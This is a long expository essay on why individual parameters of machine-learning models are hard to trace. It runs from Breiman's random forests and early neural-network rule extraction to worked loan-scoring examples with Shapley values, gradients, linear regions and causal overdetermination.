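Breiman argues that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. An analyst who wants to predict something from five of 30 variables can pick from about 140,000 sets of five, and often many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrates this with three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

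Two lenders with equally accurate models could thus refuse the same applicant for different reasons. Each reason would be true of that lender's model, but neither would be the one correct explanation of why the applicant is a poor risk.

Breiman also helped develop methods that gave up readable parameters for accuracy. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a case, such as whether debt exceeds 40%, and each answer determines the next question. Breiman once showed Colorado judges a tree for predicting delays in criminal cases. One branch was for an especially slow district, and he overheard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

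A random forest combines many such trees, often about 100. Each tree is grown on a slightly different sample of the data, with some randomness in the choice of questions, and the forest's prediction is the majority vote. In Breiman's tests, replacing a single tree with a forest cut the error in recognising letters from 12.4% to 3.4%, but the error in predicting diabetes only from 25.3% to 24.2%. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

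Breiman's analysis of 155 hepatitis patients suggests that readable coefficients can point to the wrong variables. Logistic regression with 19 variables mispredicted survival 17.4% of the time, not much better than the 20.6% error from predicting that everyone would live. Its coefficients made variables 7 and 11 look most important, but a logistic regression using only those two had an error of 22.9%. A random forest had an error of 12.3%. Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the forest's error rose. Variables 12 and 17, which were highly correlated, stood out as the most important. Logistic regression using only variable 12 had an error of 15.7%, lower than with all 19 variables.

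This is a small dataset, and several statisticians replied that Breiman had gone too far. Brad Efron, who had analysed data from the same patients, noted that in earlier repeated analyses variable 19 had appeared about as often as variables 12 and 17 combined. He also warned that it is easy to favour a new method by accident when comparing it with an old one. David Cox objected that prediction is often not enough, because people also want to know what would happen under conditions unlike those in the data. Hoadley disputed that accurate models have to be unreadable, and Rudin now argues that for noisy records such as credit data they usually don't.

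Forests nevertheless became widely used, and so did boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Lenders now use boosted trees to score applicants. Emmert-Streib and colleagues class both methods, like deep networks, as black boxes, so models began to lose readable parameters well before deep learning came to dominate image recognition in 2012.

Most of the numbers stored in a forest are thresholds on named features, such as "debt above 42%". But a forest may test debt hundreds of times, at different thresholds and after different earlier tests, and each test can affect only one vote out of a hundred. So a parameter can belong to a named feature and still do little to explain a decision. The inputs still have names, though, so a lender can change the debt figure from 50% to 30%, run the forest again and tell the applicant whether the decision changes.

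## Deep networks: the features are learned and no one assigns them a meaning

Unlike a random forest for loan decisions, a deep network may start from inputs with no useful names, such as pixels or fragments of words. Training produces the features that the rest of the network uses.

### The perceptron and its limits

Early neural networks could not learn their own features. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s and built a machine, the Mark I, that classified simple shapes. Partly random wiring connected its 400 light sensors to 512 intermediate units. Training adjusted only the weights between those units and eight outputs, at most about 4,100 in total, so it could change how much each intermediate feature counted but not the feature itself.

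The simplest perceptron is a single neuron that outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) cites Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 result that a network with no hidden neurons can represent only linear boundaries between classes.

Suppose a lender wants a person to review any application where exactly one of two credit agencies reports a missed payment. Let A and B be 1 if the respective agency reports one and 0 if not. A perceptron with weights a and b and bias c would need

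a + c > 0 and b + c > 0 (one report, so review)

c ≤ 0 and a + b + c ≤ 0 (no reports or two, so no review)

Adding the first pair gives a + b + 2c > 0 and adding the second gives a + b + 2c ≤ 0, so no values of a, b and c satisfy both.

One more feature solves the problem. If h is 1 when both agencies report a missed payment and 0 otherwise, then A + B − 2h − 0.5 is positive only when exactly one does. A statistician could add h by hand, or a hidden neuron can compute it as ReLU(A + B − 1). Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), discuss this problem, usually called XOR, and note that enough hidden neurons with the right connections can produce any mapping from inputs to outputs. Finding the right connections was difficult because past cases show what the output should have been, but not what a hidden neuron should have done.

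### Backpropagation

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised a solution, backpropagation, which other researchers had found earlier in different forms. It calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, working backwards from the output:

1. Run the network on a past case and store every activation.
2. Measure the error by comparing the output with the known answer.
3. Calculate how fast the error would grow if the output neuron's weighted sum increased slightly. Craven describes this as assigning "blame".
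4. Pass the blame back one layer at a time. A hidden neuron receives the blame of each neuron it feeds, multiplied by the connecting weight. With ReLU, a neuron whose activation was zero receives none.
5. For each weight, multiply the blame of the neuron it leads into by the number that came in through that connection. Then shift the weight a small step in the opposite direction.

The neuron in the first loan example has weights of −0.5 for income and 6 for debt. Suppose a past borrower with an income of 4 (in tens of thousands) and a debt ratio of 0.5 repaid the loan, although the network gave a high refusal score. If the neuron's blame is 0.4, multiplying it by each input gives 1.6 for income and 0.2 for debt. With a step size of 0.01, the income weight moves to −0.516 and the debt weight to 5.998. The income weight changes eight times as much only because the lender records income as 4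 and debt as 0.5.

Training adjusts every weight in this way solely to reduce the error. Nothing in the procedure requires a weight or neuron to represent anything.

Neurons can nevertheless end up with a recognisable meaning. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986), by the same three researchers, reports that hidden neurons "come to represent important features of the task domain". In one example, which also appears in Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), a network with about 600 parameters learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input, so the inputs contained no information about nationality or age.

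After training, one hidden neuron mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had supplied these features. Researchers named them afterwards by inspecting the weights, which they could do because the network was tiny and they knew everything about the two families. Even some single weights made sense, such as the one from Colin's input to the nationality neuron.

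### Concepts as patterns over many neurons

The simplest way to represent concepts in a network is to give each its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and observe that it is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many concepts. Ten on-off neurons can represent ten concepts locally, but they have 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns.

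The family network represented Colin as a pattern over six neurons, and the nationality neuron was part of the pattern for all 24 people. That neuron had a meaning of its own, but neurons in a distributed representation need not have one. Suppose neurons 1 and 3 in the loan network are active for applicants who have just changed jobs, and neurons 2 and 3 for applicants with several new loans. Someone looking only at neuron 3 could not tell which of these applied and would need to see the whole pattern.

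The philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that this is fundamental to how neural networks represent abstract concepts, according to Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. Craven likewise gives it as one reason why trained networks are hard to understand. Another is that the effect of one input often depends on the values of others. (A later hypothesis, superposition, adds that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.)

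### Extracting rules from networks

In the 1990s, many researchers hoped to extract rules like MYCIN's from trained networks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to explain their outputs. They distinguished "decompositional" methods, which derive rules from the weights of individual neurons, from "pedagogical" methods, which treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Some methods combined the two.

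Craven illustrates rule extraction with a perceptron that has five yes-or-no inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. Three rules describe exactly when it outputs "yes": when the first three inputs are all true, when the first and second are true and the fifth is false, and when the first and third are true and the fifth is false. Searching for such rules quickly becomes unmanageable as inputs are added, because a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. With n inputs there are 3^n possible rules, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs.

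Craven and Shavlik presented the best-known pedagogical method, TREPAN, in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN builds a decision tree that imitates the network. For a loan network, it would first label each past applicant with the network's decision, ignoring whether the applicant had repaid. It would then look for the question that best separates the network's refusals from its approvals. Questions can take the form "are at least two of these three statements true?", which often keeps the tree small.

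An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data after a few questions because few past applicants remain in each branch. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial applicants who fit the branch and having the network label them too, so that it can consider at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. It first extends the branch where a new question could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. If 30% of applicants reach a branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 20% of them, the branch has a priority of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. TREPAN would extend it before a branch with 10% of applicants and 50% disagreement, which has a priority of 0.05.

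Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, with trees of at most 15 questions, and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Finding promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
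| Finding protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Predicting politicians' parties from votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were also smaller than C4.5's. For protein-coding DNA, they needed an average of 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. So training a network first can be useful even for someone who intends to use only the tree.

The trees are less convincing as explanations of the network. For heart disease, the tree's diagnosis differed from the network's for about one patient in 17, so for those patients it explained a diagnosis the network had not made. Even where the two agreed, they could have reached the same answer in different ways, because TREPAN does not use the network's weights. Craven and Shavlik also took the trees' small size as evidence that people could understand them, but did not test this on readers.

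### Photographs, speech and text

Craven's individual networks averaged between about 270 and 2,600 parameters, depending on the task. His largest system, which combined 20 networks to diagnose telephone faults, had about 10,800. AlexNet, the network from Hinton's group, had 60 million. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest after learning from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry, which relied on features that people had designed.

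Engineers gained accuracy on some tasks by giving up named features. *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021) gives the detection of cancer in medical images as an example of a task for which nobody can write explicit rules. Microsoft researchers reported in 2011 that a deep network had cut the share of wrongly transcribed words in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2015, deep networks had also overtaken older statistical methods in translation and text classification, though by smaller margins than in vision, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026). The gain can be slight or absent where people already have good features. Hoadley's credit scorecard, for example, predicted slightly better than a neural network.

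In today's language models, even the inputs may not correspond to anything meaningful. Keller and Eisenmann describe how a common program for preparing text splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each fragment into a list of numbers, which training also sets, and later layers adjust these numbers according to the surrounding text. Most of the training is predicting the next fragment. Browne and Swift note that Microsoft's Turing-NLG, a notably large language model of 2020, had 17 billion parameters. The largest that Cammarata discussed in 2026 had trillions.

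### Why rule extraction did not keep up

TREPAN can be applied to any classifier, however many parameters it has, but for photographs its tests would be about pixels, such as whether at least three of a given ten are dark. It also generates artificial cases by drawing a value for each feature separately. This gives plausible patients or loan applicants, but doing the same for every pixel would give something like television static, and a network's outputs for static reveal little about how it classifies photographs. More generally, *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) reports that rules extracted from deep networks can become very complicated, and that the methods are hard to apply to complex inputs.

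Methods that examine the neurons have to describe every layer in terms of the one before, so the number of rules grows. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the running time of two such methods grows exponentially. Verifying the rules is also difficult. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deciding whether a rule holds for every possible input can be co-NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in all cases.

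Browne and Swift write that researchers rarely mentioned rule extraction once deep learning became dominant, although similar methods survived as "knowledge distillation", which trains a simpler model to imitate a network. Interest in explanation revived with a programme started in 2017 by DARPA, which had earlier supported explainable expert systems. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, summarise its two goals as making models more explainable without losing much performance, and helping people understand and work with them. DARPA proposed three strategies: building models that are readable from the start, getting deep networks to learn features that people can interpret, and imitating an opaque model with a readable one, as TREPAN had done.

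Odense and d'Avila Garcez later tested rule extraction inside small networks that recognised handwritten digits. For each neuron they examined, they looked for a rule of the form "this neuron is active if at least M of these N neurons in the layer before are active". Simple rules described the last layer with about 99% accuracy in two networks, but failed in a third that was trained differently. In the hidden layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate. They suspect that many inputs individually matter too little to be included in a rule but have a significant effect together, though they acknowledge that a better search might find better rules.

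Even the successful rules have conditions that are hard to interpret. A rule such as "if at least two of neurons 14, 60 and 101 are active, the digit is a 7" has the same form as MYCIN's rules, but nobody has said what neuron 60 responds to.

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, try to assign meanings to neurons. They select the neurons that best distinguish one class from the others, build rules from them, and then look for what activates each neuron. In a six-layer language model that sorts Twitter posts by emotion, they infer that a neuron depends on a keyword if hiding that word makes the neuron's activation fall below its threshold. This works when someone can list the likely words or phrases in advance. Geng and colleagues consider finding meanings for neurons across different tasks and models an open challenge.

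## Why the effect of one parameter depends on the others

Even if researchers worked out what every neuron responds to, many people would still expect single parameters to be untraceable, because a deep network applies one nonlinear step after another. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The effect of a parameter on the output depends on the input and on other parameters.
2. The separate effects of several parameters do not add up to their joint effect, so nobody can divide an output among them without choosing a rule.
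3. In a deep network, a parameter affects the output along more paths than anyone could list.
4. Therefore, no statement about a single parameter can be the reason for a decision.

Steps 1 to 3 are correct, and a network with nine parameters is enough to show the first two. Step 4 does not follow from them without further assumptions.

### A network with two hidden neurons

Suppose again that a lender wants a person to review any application where exactly one of two credit agencies reports a missed payment. Let x1 be 1 if agency A reports one and 0 if not, and let x2 be the same for agency B. This network gives 1 for a review and 0 for no review:

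h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

| Missed payment reported by | x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agency | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both agencies | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h1 counts the reports. The neuron h2 is active only when both agencies report, and the output weight of −2 then cancels the count. The network comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, and Jurafsky and Martin (2024) also use it in *Speech and Language Processing*. According to the chapter, other weights would compute the same function, and training would usually not find whole numbers like these. People chose these weights by hand, so the purpose of every part is known. If the effects of single parameters are hard to describe here, the reason cannot be that we don't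 know what the parts are for.

### One weight, different effects

Call the weight from x1 to h2 w1, and the weight from x2 to h2 w2. Both are 1.

When only agency A reports, setting w1 to zero lowers the sum inside h2 from 0 to −1. ReLU turns both sums into 0, so the output stays at 1. When both agencies report, the same change lowers the sum from 1 to 0. This lowers h2 from 1 to 0 and raises the output from 0 to 2, so the application goes to review.

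Even in a scorecard, a parameter's effect can depend on the input. In a logistic regression, the debt coefficient contributes more for an applicant with more debt. But that contribution depends only on the coefficient and its own feature, whereas the effect of w1, which carries agency A's report, depends on what agency B reports. *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that a linear model cannot represent this dependence because it must apply a fixed coefficient to x2, whatever the value of x1.

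The effect of w1 also depends on the other parameters. If the output weight on h2 were −1 instead of −2, setting w1 to zero when both agencies report would add 1 to the output rather than 2. If the bias in h2 were −3, no combination of reports would activate h2, and setting w1 to zero would never change the output.

The effect of w1 also depends on how it is changed. When only A reports, lowering w1 has no effect, but raising it to 1.1 makes h2 equal to 0.1 and lowers the output to 0.8. Testing w1 only by removing it would therefore miss the effect of increasing it for this applicant.

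### Dividing the credit

When both agencies report, setting w2 to zero also raises the output from 0 to 2, and so does setting both weights to zero. The separate effects add up to 4, but the joint effect is 2, because setting either weight to zero turns h2 off, and setting the other to zero then has no further effect.

Someone who removes the weights one after the other will therefore credit the whole effect to whichever weight they remove first. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a group's winnings among its members, avoids this by averaging over all the possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to the parts of a neural network. For a network with n parts, the contribution of part i is

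φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

V(S) is the result when only the parts in the set S are in place, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. The formula averages the difference that part i makes, first over the sets of each size and then over the sizes.

If the parts are w1 and w2 and both agencies have sent reports, the output is 0 with both weights in place and 2 otherwise. Adding w1 first doesn't change the output, but adding it after w2 lowers the output by 2, so its average effect is −1. The same is true of w2, so each weight gets credit for half of the 2-point drop.

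Ghorbani and Zou give good reasons for preferring this formula. It is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. A part that never makes a difference gets zero, and two parts that are always interchangeable get equal shares. If the result is the sum of two measures, such as accuracy on two test cases, a part's share of the result is the sum of its shares for each measure.

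The Shapley value of w1 still depends on the input. It is −1 when both agencies report and 0 otherwise. It also depends on which parts the calculation includes. If the output weight of −2 counts as a third part, the output falls from 2 to 0 only when all three are in place, and each one's share shrinks to two-thirds of a point. Removing w1 alone changes the output by 2 if w2 is in place and by 0 if it is not. The Shapley value is correct as an average of these changes, but it gives a loan officer little idea of how the network works.

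Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because n parts form 2^n sets. The nine-parameter network has 512 sets, and for AlexNet's 60 million parameters, the number of sets has about 18 million digits. Ghorbani and Zou worked with filters, which are neurons that a network applies at many places in an image. Even the 17,216 filters of the image network Inception-v3 were far too many for an exact calculation, so they estimated the values by sampling random orders of removal and concentrated on the filters most likely to matter. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this took fewer than 10,000 samples for most filters and gave very similar results to ordinary sampling, which took roughly 100,000. Useful estimates are therefore feasible, at least for thousands of parts.

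### Gradients and paths

A gradient is much cheaper. It measures how fast the output changes as one parameter changes slightly, with everything else fixed. Suppose a weight w leads from neuron j to neuron i. By the chain rule of calculus,

∂y/∂w = a(j) × ∂y/∂z(i)

where a(j) is the activation of neuron j and z(i) is the weighted sum inside neuron i. The last factor depends on everything between neuron i and the output:

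∂y/∂z(i) = ReLU′(z(i)) × Σ w(i→k) × ∂y/∂z(k)

The sum covers every neuron k in the next layer, and ReLU′ is 1 if the neuron's input sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. Backpropagation uses the same calculation to determine how much each part of the network contributed to an error.

When both agencies report, the gradient for w1 is 1 × 1 × (−2) = −2. The first factor is agency A's report. The second is 1 because h2 is on, and whether h2 is on depends on both reports, both weights and the bias. The third is the output weight. Even in this network, the gradient of one parameter depends on nearly everything that feeds into h2 or comes out of it.

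The gradient with respect to w1 is −2, which correctly predicts that removing w1 will add 2 to the output. The gradient with respect to w2 is also −2, so together they predict that removing both weights will add 4. This second prediction is wrong because the gradients don't account for ReLU preventing h2 from falling below zero.

Expanding the formula layer by layer turns the gradient into a sum over all paths from the weight to the output, where each path contributes the product of the rates of change along it. *Calculus on Computational Graphs* warns that the number of paths can easily explode. In a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, a path passes through one neuron in each layer, so there are 1,000^10 = 10^30 paths between one input and the output. A billion computers, each listing a billion paths a second, would need about 30,000 years to list them all.

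Backpropagation can calculate a gradient without listing every path through the network. It adds up the contributions of the paths that meet at each neuron before moving back another layer, so it uses each of the network's roughly nine million weights only about once.

The number of paths through a network is a better argument against finding reasons for a decision than against measuring a weight's contribution to it, but it isn't conclusive. Explaining what a first-layer weight did would require summarising the 10^27 paths that run through it. That may be impossible, but a sum of very many terms can also have a simple description. For example, the pressure in a tyre results from an enormous number of molecular collisions, but can be described by a single reading on a gauge.

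### When the gradient is zero

A parameter can have a gradient of zero and still be decisive. Suppose the lender changes its policy and reviews any application with at least one missed payment. Let x1 and x2 now be the number of missed payments that each agency reports, and let

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The output is 0 if there are no missed payments and 1 if there are any. If agency A reports two missed payments and agency B reports none, the sum inside the ReLU is −1 and the output is 1. Slightly changing the weight on x1 leaves the sum negative and the output unchanged, so the gradient for that weight is zero. But setting the weight to zero would raise the sum to 1 and drop the output to 0, so this application goes to review only because of that weight, even though its gradient is zero.

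Jurafsky and Martin call a neuron saturated when its output is so close to its maximum that the slope is nearly zero. They are describing smooth functions such as the one that converts log-odds into probabilities in logistic regression. Raising that function's input from 10 to 11 increases the probability by 0.00003, while lowering it from 10 to 0 cuts the probability from almost 1 to 0.5. A single ReLU has no maximum output, but a network of ReLUs can have one, as in the lender's new formula.

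Saturation makes gradients a flawed measure of importance. Removing the weight and running the network again avoids this problem for this applicant, but fails when two causes saturate the same neuron, as happens below.

### Linear regions

For any one input, a ReLU network is simpler than its formula suggests. Suppose the agencies in the original example report the probability that the applicant has missed a payment, so x1 and x2 can be anything from 0 to 1. If they add up to less than 1, h2 is off and

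y = x1 + x2

If they add up to more than 1, both hidden neurons are on and

y = 2 − x1 − x2

Each of these areas is a linear region, a set of inputs for which the same neurons are on and the network computes a single weighted sum. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains that stacking more layers of ReLU neurons always produces another function made up of linear pieces.

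Each applicant has an exact scorecard. If the agencies report 0.7 and 0.6, the output is 0.7 and the coefficient on each report is −1, the sum of +1 through h1 and −2 through h2. For an applicant with reports of 0.3 and 0.2, the coefficient on each is +1, so more evidence of a missed payment makes a review more likely instead of less.

The scorecard is reliable only within its region. For someone with no reported missed payments, the first applicant's formula gives 2, but the network gives 0. The usefulness of such scorecards therefore depends partly on how many regions there are.

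There can be a great many. Montúfar and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, consider networks with n0 inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. They prove that the largest possible number of regions grows at least as fast as

(n/n0)^((L − 1) × n0) × n^n0

Each extra layer multiplies this by (n/n0)^n0, where n is the number of neurons per layer and n0 the number of inputs. With two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, the factor is 100, and ten layers can produce more than 10^20 regions. The same 200 neurons in a single layer can produce at most 20,101 regions, the largest number of pieces into which 200 straight lines can cut a plane.

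These are the most regions that carefully chosen weights can produce, and ordinary networks have far fewer. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) counts the combinations of neurons that can be on. It proves that, for random starting weights, the average number is at most about the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, however many layers there are. For 200 neurons and two inputs, that is 40,000. In the paper's experiments, the numbers stayed close to this limit during training, even when the task was pure memorisation, which should reward having as many regions as possible.

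Hanin and Rolnick's limit is a serious objection to the popular idea that depth alone gives a network a huge number of regions. The limit is weaker for photographs, because the number of inputs is in the exponent. A greyscale image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 100 inputs, which puts the limit at 10^400 for a network of 10,000 neurons. Even if a network had few regions, its individual weights would be no easier to explain, because every coefficient in every region still combines many of them.

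### When two causes each suffice

Philosophers and lawyers faced similar problems long before anyone removed weights from a network. The usual test of whether one event caused another is whether the second would have happened "but for" the first. David Lewis turned this idea into a detailed theory in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference" compared with what would have happened without it.

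The "but for" test fails in cases of overdetermination, where two causes are each sufficient. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest. In one version, either match would burn down the whole forest. The forest would still have burned if only one match had been dropped, so neither match counts as a cause under the test.

The lender's second formula behaves like this forest when each agency reports one missed payment. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either weight alone is set to zero, but falls to 0 if both are. Someone who tested one weight at a time would conclude that neither contributed to the review. The gradient for each weight is also zero. The Shapley value gives each weight half the credit.

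In Halpern and Pearl's other version, the forest burns only if both arsonists drop their matches. The weights w1 and w2 in the original network work this way when both agencies report, because h2 turns on only if both weights are in place. Testing them one at a time credits each with the full effect of 2. The method therefore counts an effect twice in the original network and misses it completely in the other.

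Lewis set overdetermination aside because he thought people had no clear judgement about such cases. Halpern and Pearl propose a more permissive test, in which an event roughly counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some altered circumstances, as long as the alteration does not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. To test the first arsonist when either match is enough, suppose that the second match was never lit. The forest still burns, but now only because of the first match. Each weight in the lender's second formula passes the same test. With the other weight at zero, the application still goes to review, and removing the remaining weight would prevent that.

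This is closer to common sense, but it gives applicants little more information they can use. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both arsonists as causes in both versions, so it alone cannot be used to tell whether one match would have been enough. It also doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. In a large network, a very large number of weights would probably count as causes. The definition is also contested. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account, and that Pearl and Halpern have revised it several times.

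It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that methods that remove one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes, and that nobody can test every combination. Redundancy is common in trained networks, and researchers have found backup components in language models that take effect only when other components are removed. But Mueller acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push an output the same way, their effects usually add up, at least partly, so removing one makes a measurable difference.

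As a partial remedy, Mueller also suggests adding a component's signal where it is missing, as well as removing it where it is present. In the lender's second formula, if neither agency reports a missed payment, adding one report from agency A raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect that removal had not shown.

Following causes step by step through the layers can be misleading too. Mueller repeats an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. The first network contains the same pattern. Reports from both agencies raise h1 from 0 to 2, and without h1 the output would be −2 instead of 0. Yet the output would also have been 0 with no reports.

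The opposite mistake is to keep only the parts that directly affect the output. Earlier researchers had mapped how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after "1", "2" and "3". Their map included a feature for the next item in a sequence, but not how the model computed it. Mueller traced the activation of that feature instead of the final output, and found earlier features for particular numbers, for lists of numbers and for increasing sequences. Any good explanation includes such intermediate steps, even if removing one of them barely changes the output.

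### Does composition destroy the components?

In a post for Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Walid Saba goes further and argues that neural networks cannot be explained even in principle. He treats explanation as inference in reverse, working back from an output to what produced it. His example is a neuron with two inputs and an activation of 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights would give that value, so nobody can recover the right one. Saba's full argument is that explanation requires meaning, meaning requires a composition that can be undone, and a neural network's composition cannot be undone.

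The activation alone does not determine what produced it. In the small network, the hidden activations are h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 whether agency A or agency B reports the missed payment, so it is impossible to tell from those two numbers which agency reported it.

But besides the activation, an investigator has the weights stored in the model, the inputs in the application, and an execution record of every product and sum. For the neuron in the first loan example, the record contains the separate terms for income, debt and bias that add up to the activation of 1.5. When ReLU turns a negative sum into zero, the record still contains the original sum.

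Saba's argument would also imply that logistic regression and rule-based systems cannot be explained, even though they can. Infinitely many combinations of income and debt give log-odds of −0.8, but a lender can still explain a logistic regression's refusal because the lender knows the applicant's income and debt. Similarly, MYCIN could reach the same conclusion through different rules, but physicians learned from its history tree which rules it had used, rather than working backwards from the conclusion.

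In a later post, *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, Saba accepts that rule-based and other symbolic systems need such a stored map, and gives a "computation graph" as an example. Neural networks also have computation graphs, which training software uses for backpropagation.

The remaining part of the argument is the demand for meaning, which Saba takes from Browne and Swift. An execution record does not supply that meaning. This is a serious problem, but it is separate from whether one can reverse the calculation. Whether people can find out what the components stand for is an experimental question. Saba answers it inconsistently in the post, first accepting that several hidden neurons together usually represent a recognisable feature, such as a cat's whiskers, and later denying that any collection of neurons has a meaning.

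### Which sense of tracing fails

None of this affects the execution record. Parameters can still have contributions, but these are not fixed like the 29 points for a late payment on a scorecard. The contribution of w1 is defined only after one specifies the applicant, the change to w1, the other parts that share the credit, and the rule for sharing it. It can then be calculated exactly or estimated.

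Reasons are less straightforward. For an applicant with reports from both agencies, the statement "Your application did not go to review because w1 is 1" passes the "but for" test. So do similar statements about w2, the bias of −1 and the output weight of −2, since changing any of them in the right way would have led to a review. To explain why w1 matters, one has to add that h2 detects when both agencies have reported a missed payment, and that the output then cancels the count. That is a good reason, and an applicant could check it, but it describes what four parameters do together. In that explanation, w1 only lets agency A's report count.

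A decision can still be traced to one number when that number's effect depends on others. The 40% debt threshold in the lender's written rule has no effect on people who earn 60,000. The lender can still give it as a reason for other applicants, because the income condition it depends on is stated in plain language in the same rule. To make sense of w1 in the small network, a person needs three more parameters, which is few enough to keep in mind. In the ten-layer network, the effect of a weight may depend on millions of others, most of which connect neurons that nobody has named.

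So step 4 is true only if no short description can replace all those other parameters. If one can, the reason lies in whatever it describes, such as the neuron h2, and the single weight is a detail of how that works. Even a neuron may be too small a unit. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that studying neurons in isolation does not show how they contribute to a network's overall behaviour, and that researchers should look for larger working parts.

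## Is nonlinearity the cause? Four test cases

The nine-parameter network is nonlinear, but a person can explain every decision it makes, so nonlinearity alone does not make a network opaque. Sogaard (2024) asks which properties do in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*.

### Five candidate causes

Like Stein and Raidl, Sogaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from the training data.

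Others have blamed opacity on five properties of deep networks: size, continuity, nonlinearity, instrumentality and incrementality. Size is the number of parameters. Continuity means that the network calculates with continuous values instead of yes-or-no values. Instrumentality means that it relies on internal quantities that nobody has given a meaning. Incrementality means that it is trained on small batches of data in turn, and the order of the batches can affect the result.

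To test a property, Sogaard adds it to a model that most people consider transparent, such as a small decision tree or a small Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a separate weight for each piece of evidence. If the model becomes opaque, the property is sufficient for opacity. Removing the property from a deep network would be a poor test, because something else might keep the network opaque. The verdicts are:

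| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order of the data makes no difference |

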